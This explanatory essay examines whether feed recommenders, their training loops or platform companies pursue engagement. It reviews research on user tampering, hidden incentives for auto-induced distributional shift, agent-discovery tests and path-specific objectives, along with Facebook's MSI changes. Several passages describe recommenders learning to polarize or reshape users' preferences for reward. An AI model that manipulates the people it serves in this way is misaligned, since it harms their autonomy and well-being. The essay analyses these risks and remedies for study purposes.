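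An auditor would therefore have to look for items that get little engagement now but increase it later. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender produced this pattern when it showed left-wing users a long run of right-wing posts that they rarely clicked. On a real platform, the pattern would be harder to interpret because rankers also show unpopular items to collect data on them. Nobody can retrain a real platform's ranker in a world where its posts have no effect on people, but a company could approximate this by training a second version without the later rewards and comparing the two feeds. If the feeds matched, effects on later behavior would not explain the original one. If they differed, the cause could still be harmless, such as telling people about a new channel.

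### How interests can drift without an aim

Myopic rankers can still have large effects over time, because each new version learns from responses to feeds that earlier versions chose. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied this loop with 100 simulated users whose tastes never change. They compared how much similar users' consumption overlapped under each recommender with the overlap under an ideal one that had access to users' true tastes. When they trained each recommender only once, the excess overlap was slight and soon faded. When they retrained at every step on all the data so far, every recommender except a random one made users behave more alike than the ideal one did. The overlap kept growing without making users better off, and the users who lost the most tended to be the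 most homogenized.

Anyone reading those logs might conclude that the users' tastes had converged, although by construction they had not. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, a 2022 paper, describes a small version of the same mistake, in which a film recommender wrongly infers that two people have the same preferences and then recommends accordingly. It proposes estimating how people would rate films if the system's earlier choices had not determined what they saw. This corrects an error of inference without having to remove any aim from the system.

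In Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, the users' tastes do change. The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, gave a simulated user a level of interest μ in each item, which can be positive or negative. She clicks with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)),

which is 50% at μ = 0 and 73% at μ = 1. A click changes her interest in that item by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item changes it by −δ. On average, one showing therefore changes her interest by δ(2P − 1). If δ is positive, this average is positive whenever she clicks more than half the time, and each increase makes the next click more likely. With δ = 0.01, an item that starts at 73% reaches 95% after roughly 280 showings. An item that starts at 27% tends to sink.

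At each of 5,000 steps, the user saw five of 100 available items. Each item had its own δ between −0.01 and 0.01, so for some items a click reduced her interest. Jiang and colleagues compared several recommenders. The "Oracle" had perfect information about her current interests and always showed the five items that interested her most. The "Optimal Oracle" showed the five items with the highest δ regardless of her current interests, a strategy the researchers describe as maximizing engagement over the long run. They also tested two bandit algorithms and a recommender that chose at random.

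All of these recommenders except the random one soon narrowed the user's top interests to about five items. The Optimal Oracle, which ranks by future growth, moved her interests fastest, followed by the Oracle, the bandits and the random recommender. The Oracle is as good as a myopic ranker can be, and it still moved her interests far from where they started. An observer who only saw her interests narrow could therefore not infer that the system looked ahead.

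Adding a little noise to the Oracle's choices sped up the drift, because the Oracle then selected, by chance, items in which the user's interest grew faster. Larger amounts slowed it. The best remedies Jiang and colleagues found were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items, so that no item is shown often enough for interest in it to grow without limit.

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts from their dot product. The system is trained only to predict likes accurately. The paper assumes that a user likes an item slightly more often than predicted when the prediction is above 50%, and slightly less often when it is below. The system raises a favorable prediction to match her behavior,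 she then likes the item slightly more often than the new prediction, and the system raises it again. Under a mild condition on the items, the paper proves that the numbers describing the user grow at every step, so the process never settles.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that her interest in cycling always grows beyond what the ranker predicts. If her interest stopped growing, the predictions would eventually match it. Still, one result from Facebook fits this kind of feedback loop. When researchers cut back borderline-nudity videos for people who had been getting a lot of them, those people's interactions rose by up to 2%. The ranker had apparently been showing more of these videos than was good even for engagement, which is easier to explain as a feedback loop than as a successful plan.

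Like the simulations of long-horizon rankers, Jiang's and Kalimeris's models both assume that exposure changes tastes, so neither tests that assumption. They are evidence that, if exposure does change tastes, it can do so even when the ranker doesn't benefit from the change.

### Impulses that users already have

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how people can spend hours on a feed and regret it even if the system never changes their preferences. It compares them to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest wants more chips and refills the bowl has made things worse while trying to help.

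In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's wishes count as what the user really wants. The reflective self gets value v from each item while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but after each item the impulsive self carries on to the next one with probability p. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the expected session length and the expected net benefit are:

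length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the part that she spends unable to stop. Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform try content of increasing moreishness:

| Moreishness p | Average session length | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
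| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness rises, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them, until she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the content that maximizes session length always leaves the user with zero benefit. Better content can produce the same session length. With p = 0 and q raised to about 0.87, the average session is again 7.5 items long, but the user's benefit is 3.75. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these cases apart, even if it wants to make its users happy.

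In a plain-language summary of the paper, Raghavan (2022) adds an example that doesn't involve impulses. Someone looking for a tutorial video might find a clear one and leave, or watch several confusing ones before she understands. The confusing videos get more engagement and leave her worse off.

This is a theoretical model with no data behind it, and it probably understates the harm. It assumes that users correctly judge whether a visit is worthwhile on average and stay away if it isn't, so visiting leaves no user worse off on average. People who underestimate how long they will scroll could end up worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes what a person gets from consuming later. Either could lead people to regret time spent on a feed, so regret alone doesn't show that the feed changed anyone's preferences.

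### Influence without an aim

Defenders of the agent view can accept all these mechanisms and reply that people need protection from systematic influence whether or not the ranker has an aim. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies manipulation that no designer intended, and distinguishes incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this is not a claim about minds. A system with no incentive could in principle still manipulate people by chance.

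Henry Ashton based his definition of intent on criminal law. Under it, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. A myopic ranker has alternatives, and it may be able to observe a change in the user from her later history. But it doesn't forecast how an item will change her, and its training gives it no benefit from the change. A long-horizon ranker that learned by trial and error may not explicitly forecast the change either.

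Harm is easier to establish without an aim. On another definition the paper discusses, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. The Oracle could harm its user in this sense just by showing her what she currently likes best. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), lawyers can also impute an intention to an AI system from its designers, its product, its user or its foreseeable effects. The last of these would cover a myopic ranker whose operator could foresee that it would narrow people's interests. But imputing an intention settles who is responsible without explaining how the ranker came to choose its outputs.

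Whether a ranker learned to maximize long-term engagement or only to predict the next response affects what a more capable version would do. A stronger long-horizon learner would search for new ways to change people and use those that increased engagement, while a stronger myopic learner would only predict the next response more accurately. The myopic system isn't necessarily safe, since accurate prediction was enough to narrow a user's interests in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. More random exploration and a steady supply of new items would slow this narrowing, but they wouldn't remove a long-horizon learner's incentive to change its users.

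## The view that the training loop is the optimizer

The argument that a myopic ranker gains nothing by changing its users applies to the learning inside a single model. Platforms also compare models and keep the better ones, and this selection can favor effects that each model's own training ignores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small simulations in which every learner optimized only for the present, but selecting among them often produced learners that accepted a loss now for a gain later. If real feeds work like this, the training loop is the optimizer, and the ranker that users interact with is its most recent output.

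### Incentives that are present but hidden

Most machine-learning methods assume that a model's future inputs will come from the same source as its past ones. A distributional shift is a change in that source, such as the first snow for a system that learned to predict crashes from summer data. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A feed ranker can cause one by changing who uses the platform, for example if inflammatory posts drive moderate users away, or by changing what the remaining users click on. Such shifts can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts and so changes its own data.

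The paper separates three claims about incentives that people often run together:

- An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the learner's score.
- The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too small, has too little data or is unlucky.

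If some types of user are easier to predict than others, any ranker scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away the users who are harder to predict. A myopic ranker's training hides this incentive, because the score for each prediction does not depend on which users return the next day. Freitas-Groff mostly doubted that real rankers would act on the incentive to change people, whereas the argument from myopia is that training hides that incentive.

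Krueger and colleagues worry that hiding an incentive does not remove it. Engineers who don't know it exists may reveal it by changing the learning algorithm, even if they don't change the score.

### A prediction task with a side effect

The researchers designed two "unit tests" to check which algorithms reveal such incentives. Each test is a tiny problem in which a learner can improve its score either as intended or by changing its own future inputs.

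In the first test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers at every step. The second number is random, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first also has mean 0, but its variance is σ² when a hidden switch is on and zero when the switch is off. The learner's loss is its squared error, so predicting 0 for both numbers minimizes its expected loss at that step. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the switch is off at the next step.

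With σ² = 1, predicting 0 for both numbers gives an average total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step while the switch is on. Predicting 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second raises the average error on the second to about 1.25, but the first number is then always 0, so its error is 0. The learner therefore lowers the total from 2 to about 1.25 by predicting the second number less accurately than it could at every step.

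Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this trick because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the present error, without accounting for the effect on the next step's first number. This adjustment pulls the second prediction toward 0.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own training is the inner loop, and the copying is the outer loop. The outer loop ranks learners by their loss on the last of the T steps. A learner that predicted more than 0.5 one step earlier has an easier first number to predict, so it tends to rank higher. The outer loop then copies it, including the parameters that produced the bad prediction.

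Learners almost always passed the test without the outer loop, but large populations often failed with it. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that happens to predict above 0.5, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

### A game against one's past self

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner's opponent is itself one step earlier. It chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one:

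| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives a learner 1/2 more reward now, whatever it did at the previous step, but reduces its reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is better for any learner with a discount factor above 1/2. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so a learner passes the test by defecting. Cooperating is like showing a new user item B in the two-item example, because it gives up reward now to produce a better situation later.

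The basic learner used REINFORCE to adjust a single parameter, its probability of defecting. It passed the test on its own, but with population-based training, large populations often learned to cooperate even though the discount factor was still 0.

Part of the explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the first one's parameters to raise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

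But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, when it scores learners on only one step. The paper explains this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because it inherited the defecting policy but its own last move was to cooperate. The original defector now earns −1/2, the lowest of the five, so the outer loop overwrites it with the copy. The cycle repeats, and the three remaining cooperators survive. The outer loop doesn't take future rewards into account, but it scores each policy in a situation that the same policy probably created.

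A single learner can make the same mistake without an outer loop. The researchers tested Q-learning, again with a discount factor of 0 and with a random move 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it kept cooperating most of the time. When such a learner switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 the first time and −1/2 each time it repeats the move, so its estimate of the value of defecting falls and it switches back. This happened only when the learner started with one stored memory of a bad result from defecting and a first state of "cooperated". Otherwise, it always ended up defecting.

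The Q-learning result qualifies the argument that myopic rankers have no training signal for changing people. Suppose a myopic ranker in the two-item example has no access to users' histories and keeps one average click rate per item. If it starts by showing B to nearly everyone for ten steps each, B's average click rate is about 67%, against 50% for A, so the ranker keeps showing B even to new users, who click on it only 40% of the time. If it starts with A and shows B only 5% of the time, B averages about 46% and the ranker stays with A. A ranker that uses each user's history, as X's does, can learn separate rates for new and returning users and avoid the error, as long as the history records what affects their clicks.

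Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its sacrifice. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was populations of ten with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

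### A simulated news feed

The researchers then built a crude news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, more often from the more loyal types. A small neural network predicts which article the user will click and chooses one for the top position. The loyalty of that user's type then changes in proportion to its interest in the article. Its interest in the article's topic also rises a little every time, to imitate the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe something they have seen before.

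Twenty networks each had their own copy of the user population. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 matching trials without it. In population-based training, an outer loop replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps. No part of the system received a reward for clicks, so any extra influence on users came from selecting for accurate prediction.

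With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster. Users' interests changed faster and moved further from where they started, and the mix of users changed faster. In these simulations, the user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Faster drift might be a side effect of better prediction, since accurate rankers narrow people's interests even when they aren't rewarded for it. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the systems at equal accuracy. Users changed less with the outer loop than with plain training when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. They conclude that only relatively strong learners can learn to respond to the incentive.

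The comparison is suggestive, but accuracy is not ideal to hold equal, because changes in users also make them easier to predict and so raise accuracy. A better control would run the same outer loop with a score that ignores any change in users. The results also hold only when the user types start out about equally common and loyalty changes faster than interests.

Context swapping failed in the feed, where it slowed learning when there was no outer loop and made no significant difference to the drift when there was one. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the user population had diverged, so a network that suited one copy could be wrong for the next.

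### A formal test for agents

In these experiments the learners are short-sighted, but the process that trains them acts as if it were far-sighted. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition formalizes the counterfactual adaptation test, and a model and the process that trained it can differ in whether they meet it.

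Their simplest counterexample is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But if its designers had expected the rewired heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

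Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but they generally don't count the policy as an agent once it is frozen.

To make the test precise, they give every variable in a causal diagram a second variable, its mechanism, which describes how it responds to its causes. In one of their examples, a mouse steps left or right on ice to find cheese. The mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so trying to step right finds it 70% of the time. The three mechanisms are the chance of slipping, the odds of the cheese being on each side, and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. An experimenter changes one of the first two, gives the mouse enough trials to learn, and checks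 whether its rule changes. If it does, they draw an arrow from the mechanism that was changed to the rule.

The experimenter can also identify the mouse's goal. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position mattered only as a means to the cheese. An arrow from a variable is "terminal" if the rule still responds to the variable's mechanism after the experimenter cuts off everything downstream of the variable. The arrow from the cheese is terminal, which identifies cheese as the goal.

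The mouse's rule can adapt to a change that comes before it learns, but if the change comes afterwards, in a single trial, the mouse applies the rule it already has, as a frozen ranker always does.

### Predicted clicks as a remedy

The test can be usefully applied to an earlier proposal for feeds. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) introduced the instrumental control incentive, which Kasirzadeh and Evans later used to define user tampering. A causal influence diagram shows whether such an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, so it can't be used to answer Freitas-Groff's point about small gains.

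Everitt and colleagues proposed to cut the path that runs through the user's opinions by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, computed from a separately trained model of the user. Their diagram has these arrows:

- The user's original opinions determine the user model, which the recommender sees when it chooses posts.
- The user model and the posts together determine the predicted clicks, which are the reward.
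- The original opinions and the posts together determine the user's later opinions.

No arrow leads from the user's later opinions to the predicted clicks, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive to change her, although the posts may still do so.

Kenton and colleagues redrew this diagram to include mechanisms. One of these is the scoring rule, which turns the user model and posts into predicted clicks. The first arrow to check runs from the scoring rule to the recommender's policy. This arrow exists because a different scoring rule would lead to a different policy, and it is terminal because training aims at predicted clicks themselves.

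The second possible arrow runs from the way people's opinions respond to posts to the scoring rule. Whether it exists depends on where the scoring rule came from. If engineers fitted the rule to past users' clicks, as is common, then people who reacted differently to posts would have produced different data and therefore a different rule. How people react then affects the policy through the scoring rule. The recommender adapts to its influence on people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as influencing them in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram shows no such incentive.

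The two-item example shows how this can happen. Suppose the engineers fit the scoring rule to old sessions in which users clicked on B 40% of the time when it was first shown and 70% after that. The rule then predicts 6.7 clicks for ten showings of B and 5.0 for ten showings of A, so a recommender trained on predicted clicks shows B. If seeing B had not changed those earlier users, the rule would predict 4.0 clicks for B, and the recommender would show A.

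Everitt and colleagues had already warned that the prediction must concern the original user and must not include the effect of earlier posts. They suggested training the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it alone. This would put B at 0.4 for every showing and remove the incentive. Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt and colleagues probably meant something like this, but object that the same diagram fits both the safe version and the unsafe one. They conclude that such diagrams are reliable only if the mechanisms of all non-decision variables are independent of one another, and they list the user-tampering paper among the works that rely on this kind of analysis. The criticism applies less to Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, since its recommender learned to polarize users regardless of how the diagram was drawn.

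The chain of arrows can also mislead in the other direction, because it exists even for a myopic ranker that shows B only to users who already like it. As with the strict definition of user tampering, one has to look at what the ranker shows users who have not yet changed.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed the safe version of the proposal into a general method. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by steering it deliberately. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. They train the system so that it gains nothing by changing those beliefs, rather than defining good beliefs and rewarding them.

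Ordinary training scores an action a by the reward it leads to, including any reward that comes from changing the delicate part Z, which here stands for the user's tastes. A path-specific objective uses instead

score of a = E[R(a, Z(ā))],

where ā is a default action and Z(ā) is what her tastes would have been after the default action. If the default in the two-item example is to show A, the objective scores B as if its click probability stayed at 0.4. Ten showings of B are then worth 4.0 clicks and ten of A are worth 5.0.

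The method allows people's tastes to change and, unlike the penalized ranker in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, imposes no penalty when they do. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. If training scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path, the agent takes the long path unless the person ends up in the river by accident, in which case it takes the short one. Likewise, a recommender trained this way would not show B to give someone a taste for it, but would show B to someone who already had that taste.

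To apply this to a feed, engineers need to estimate Z(ā). They can simulate the user's tastes under some trusted default policy, assume a rule for how tastes usually develop, or freeze tastes at their present state. Everitt and colleagues took the last approach when they proposed rewarding clicks predicted by a frozen user model.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in Krueger's simulated feed with 100 random seeds. They kept the outer loop but changed the score it used to select networks, so that changes in users' interests no longer counted. Interests drifted less than with the usual score, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. This test is close to the control missing from the original experiment, and it supports the claim that the outer loop had been selecting for changes in users. It isn't a perfect control, because the new score also favors networks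 that suit users' original or simulated tastes.

The rerun also shows more fully why context swapping failed. Swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift. Later it improved accuracy, and more accurate networks showed people the same topics more often, so interests ended up drifting more.

### Objections to the remedy

Interests still drifted under every version of the new objective. They drifted somewhat even when the system chose articles at random, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that influence without an incentive is unlikely to do harm. They think political views might be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many sides, but they know of no way to prove it. They give the counterexample of a user for whom the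 most interesting content is also radicalizing, which a system would still show even if it had no incentive to radicalize anyone.

The score is also hard to measure, because it depends on what a user with her old tastes would have clicked after seeing a feed that in fact changed them, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, no experiment can determine such effects without further assumptions. In a simulation, the programmer can supply those assumptions, but a platform would have to rely on its user model. A commenter in a forum discussion of the predicted-clicks proposal pointed out that learning from only one post per user would leave very little training data.

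*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman 2021), the post that started that discussion, argues that the model may be unable to identify what it should hold fixed. The post imagines a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players in order to sell weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy mace comes to overrate maces, and also learns how to use one. The designers tell the algorithm to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of maces had not changed. But opinion and skill changed together in all the data, so a model that attributes the purchases to skill fits just as well as one that attributes them to opinion. The skill-based model predicts the same sales with opinion held fixed, and the algorithm therefore keeps choosing mace-wielding opponents.

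Feeds probably have this problem all the time. Someone who watches cycling videos may learn about races and come to care about them in the same week. If the designers protect her tastes but let the ranker benefit from informing her, the ranker's model could attribute the whole rise in clicks to what she learned.

In the comments, one of the incentives paper's authors agreed that a system may still influence a variable it has no incentive to control. The term "instrumental control incentive" was chosen partly to make that clear, since it covers only influence that serves as a means to an end. Armstrong replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the protected variable on purpose.

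The method also protects only what its designers choose to protect. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty, on the grounds that a recommender may build loyalty by giving good service. As intended, the mix of users changed about as fast as before. A system with no incentive to change anyone's interests can therefore still gain by driving away users who are hard to predict.

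### What is left of the deployed model

Even if the training loop is the agent, the deployed ranker can harm people, though it may look as blameless as the rock in the pipe. Once trained, Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender was a fixed policy that polarized left-wing users by showing them posts they disliked. It would have kept showing those posts even if they had stopped polarizing anyone, so it was not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

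Under this definition, oddly, two identical models can deserve different descriptions. Suppose one platform arrives at a ranker by selecting for its effects on users, while another arrives at exactly the same parameters by luck. The feeds would be the same, but only the first platform's process would have produced a different ranker if people had reacted differently. The parameters are enough to predict tomorrow's feed, but the training process matters for predicting the next version, or what will happen when engineers fix one harmful behavior and retrain, since a loop that selected for that behavior may well produce the same result in another way.

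Kenton and colleagues say only that a trained policy "in general" fails the test, so there may be exceptions. A ranker that reads a user's history can respond to her new behavior without any change in its parameters. Usually it is only following her tastes. But if training covered many users who respond to posts differently, a long-horizon ranker could learn to detect from a user's history which posts increase her later engagement, and show her those posts. It would then pass a version of the test while frozen.

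It also isn't obvious where one system ends and another begins. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in reinforcement learning that combines a critic, which predicts the reward of each action, with an actor, which takes the action the critic rates highest. Someone who treats only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, since the critic aims only to predict accurately. But the critic and actor together plainly do select actions for their effects, as a diagram that merges them into one decision shows. X's ranker is similarly divided into a model and scoring code, so the fact that the model only predicts doesn't settle what the two do together.

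For a myopic ranker, however, the combination selects for the next reaction, so whether the loop is an agent depends on which outcome is being considered. Retraining would change the ranker's choices if posts started to attract different clicks, so the loop is an agent with respect to immediate engagement. The ranker would generally make the same choices for a new user whether or not posts changed her later tastes, so the loop is not an agent with respect to those tastes.

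Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest how a training loop could come to favor models that change their users. Each network served the same users again after changing them, and the outer loop scored it on the result. A company could create similar conditions by assigning each candidate model its own group of users for a month and keeping the model with the most return visits. This test gives credit for changing people even if every candidate is myopic, which a comparison on old logs does not. The effect may be weak, since testing a few candidates a month allows much less selection than copying networks within a large population every few steps. Here the outer loop also includes the employees who run the tests and choose what to measure.

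## The view that the company is the optimizer

The employees who test a ranker also decide what it should predict, how much each prediction counts and which version users get. Some writers therefore hold that the company optimizes engagement and the ranker is a tool it uses to do so. This view has the advantage of attributing the goal to the company, since most people already agree that companies have goals.

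Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) supplies many of the facts behind this view. Narayanan writes that platform companies want advertising revenue, users who keep coming back, and perhaps some civic good. These goals don't help software decide which post to show each user, because nobody can measure how a single post affects revenue a year later. Engagement gives the software feedback on every post, so companies use it as a proxy. The companies therefore give the ranker an objective that differs from their own goals, and they can replace it when it serves those goals badly.

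In 2012, YouTube switched from ranking videos by click-through rate to ranking them by expected watch time, because clickbait thumbnails had spread across the site. Suppose 10% of viewers click on one video and watch for half a minute, while 5% click on another and watch for four minutes. The first video gets more clicks, but it averages 0.05 minutes of watch time per showing, compared with 0.2 for the second. A ranker trained on clicks could not have made this switch, because switching reduces clicks.

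Laura Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that social media companies' business models drive the decisions of the people who design their feeds. She compares feeds to cars, whose safest design is sometimes not the most profitable.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family over professionally produced content. He cited research that passive viewing was bad for people's well-being, and said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

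*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive, found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and the company feared they might eventually leave. One employee combined the two motives in a training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

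The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Narayanan concluded from leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions that each post's score was a weighted sum of predicted interactions, as at X, adjusted for "affinity", or how close the user is to the poster. He thinks the affinity term was a deliberate attempt to counteract engagement optimization. If people engaged more with their friends' posts, the model would already have learned that, so engineers needed the extra term only to rank friends' posts higher than predicted engagement would.

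Starting in 2017, Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression than a like would show (Nieman Lab, 2021). Under the 2018 system, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth five points, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. The company also asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful and used the answers to help tune the formula, according to a CNN story published by KEYT.

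With these weights and equal affinity, a family photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a long comment scores 0.5. An argumentative article with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a long comment scores 0.95.

Facebook tested the change in August 2018. Time spent had declined, as Zuckerberg predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. The company had thus accepted a loss on one measure of engagement for gains on others, which a system built only to maximize time spent would not do.

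Internal researchers reported that many users surveyed that summer said their feeds had become worse. They also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 two of the researchers reported on conversations with European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

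The Polish estimate is the most direct evidence that the change affected what people posted, although a party has an interest in blaming Facebook for its own tone. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that the algorithm rewarded divisive posts, but his company had also lost traffic because of the change. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. This is weak evidence because the count began with the Catalan crisis of fall 2017, before Facebook changed the algorithm.

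Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, developed several fixes. One reduced "downstream MSI", a boost for posts likely to attract comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it to other content. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." He judged the fix by its effect on the metric, although the company had introduced the metric as a way to improve users' well-being.

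The company did change the weights. In 2020 it cut the value of a reshare to 1.5 points, and by that September an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Comments remained by far the most valuable interaction. Narayanan suspects this fix backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

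### A/B tests as selection

Most of these decisions depended on experiments, and an A/B test can reward even a myopic ranker for changing its users.

Suppose two myopic rankers in the two-item example are trained on different samples of the same logs. One correctly predicts that a new user will click on item B with probability 0.4, so it shows A. The other overestimates that probability and shows B. In a test that ends after one item, the accurate ranker gets 0.5 clicks on average and the inaccurate one gets 0.4. In a ten-item test, the accurate ranker gets 5.0 and the inaccurate one gets 6.7, so a company that chooses by total clicks will release the inaccurate one. The length of the test determines how much later clicks count, as the discount factor does for later rewards in reinforcement learning.

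Retraining on more data would correct this mistake. But rankers also differ in ways that retraining doesn't change, such as the weight on a reply or the share of posts from strangers. A higher reply weight might draw people into arguments that bring them back the next morning. If so, rankers with the higher weight will do better in tests of return visits, even though their models still predict only the next reaction.

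Selecting rankers by A/B test also avoids part of the noise problem that Freitas-Groff raised, because the test compares two groups and doesn't require tracing anyone's click to an earlier item. Suppose half of all users open the app on a given day. With a million users in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 percentage points, so the test will usually detect a ranker that raises the share of users who open the app by 0.2 points.

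Small gains can also add up. Suppose each candidate ranker changes immediate engagement by a random amount x, and later engagement, through its effect on users, by an independent random amount y. Both average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1%. The company tests ten candidates, measures only the sum x + y, and keeps the best. The winner's sum is about 0.22% on average, and half of that comes from y. After 50 rounds, if the gains persist and add up, changes in users have raised engagement by more than 5%, even if nobody measured y separately or knew it existed. If the company had measured only x, the average gain from y would have been zero.

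This calculation assumes that tests have no noise and last long enough for y to appear, which is often untrue of real tests. Narayanan points out that a company usually cannot wait six months for a result, and that too much else changes in that time for it to tell which change made people quit. Facebook did run some long tests. In one, showing more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year. A short test would have selected the wrong version even for the company's own purposes. A/B testing therefore selects best for habits that form within days or weeks, and poorly for slow changes in what people care about.

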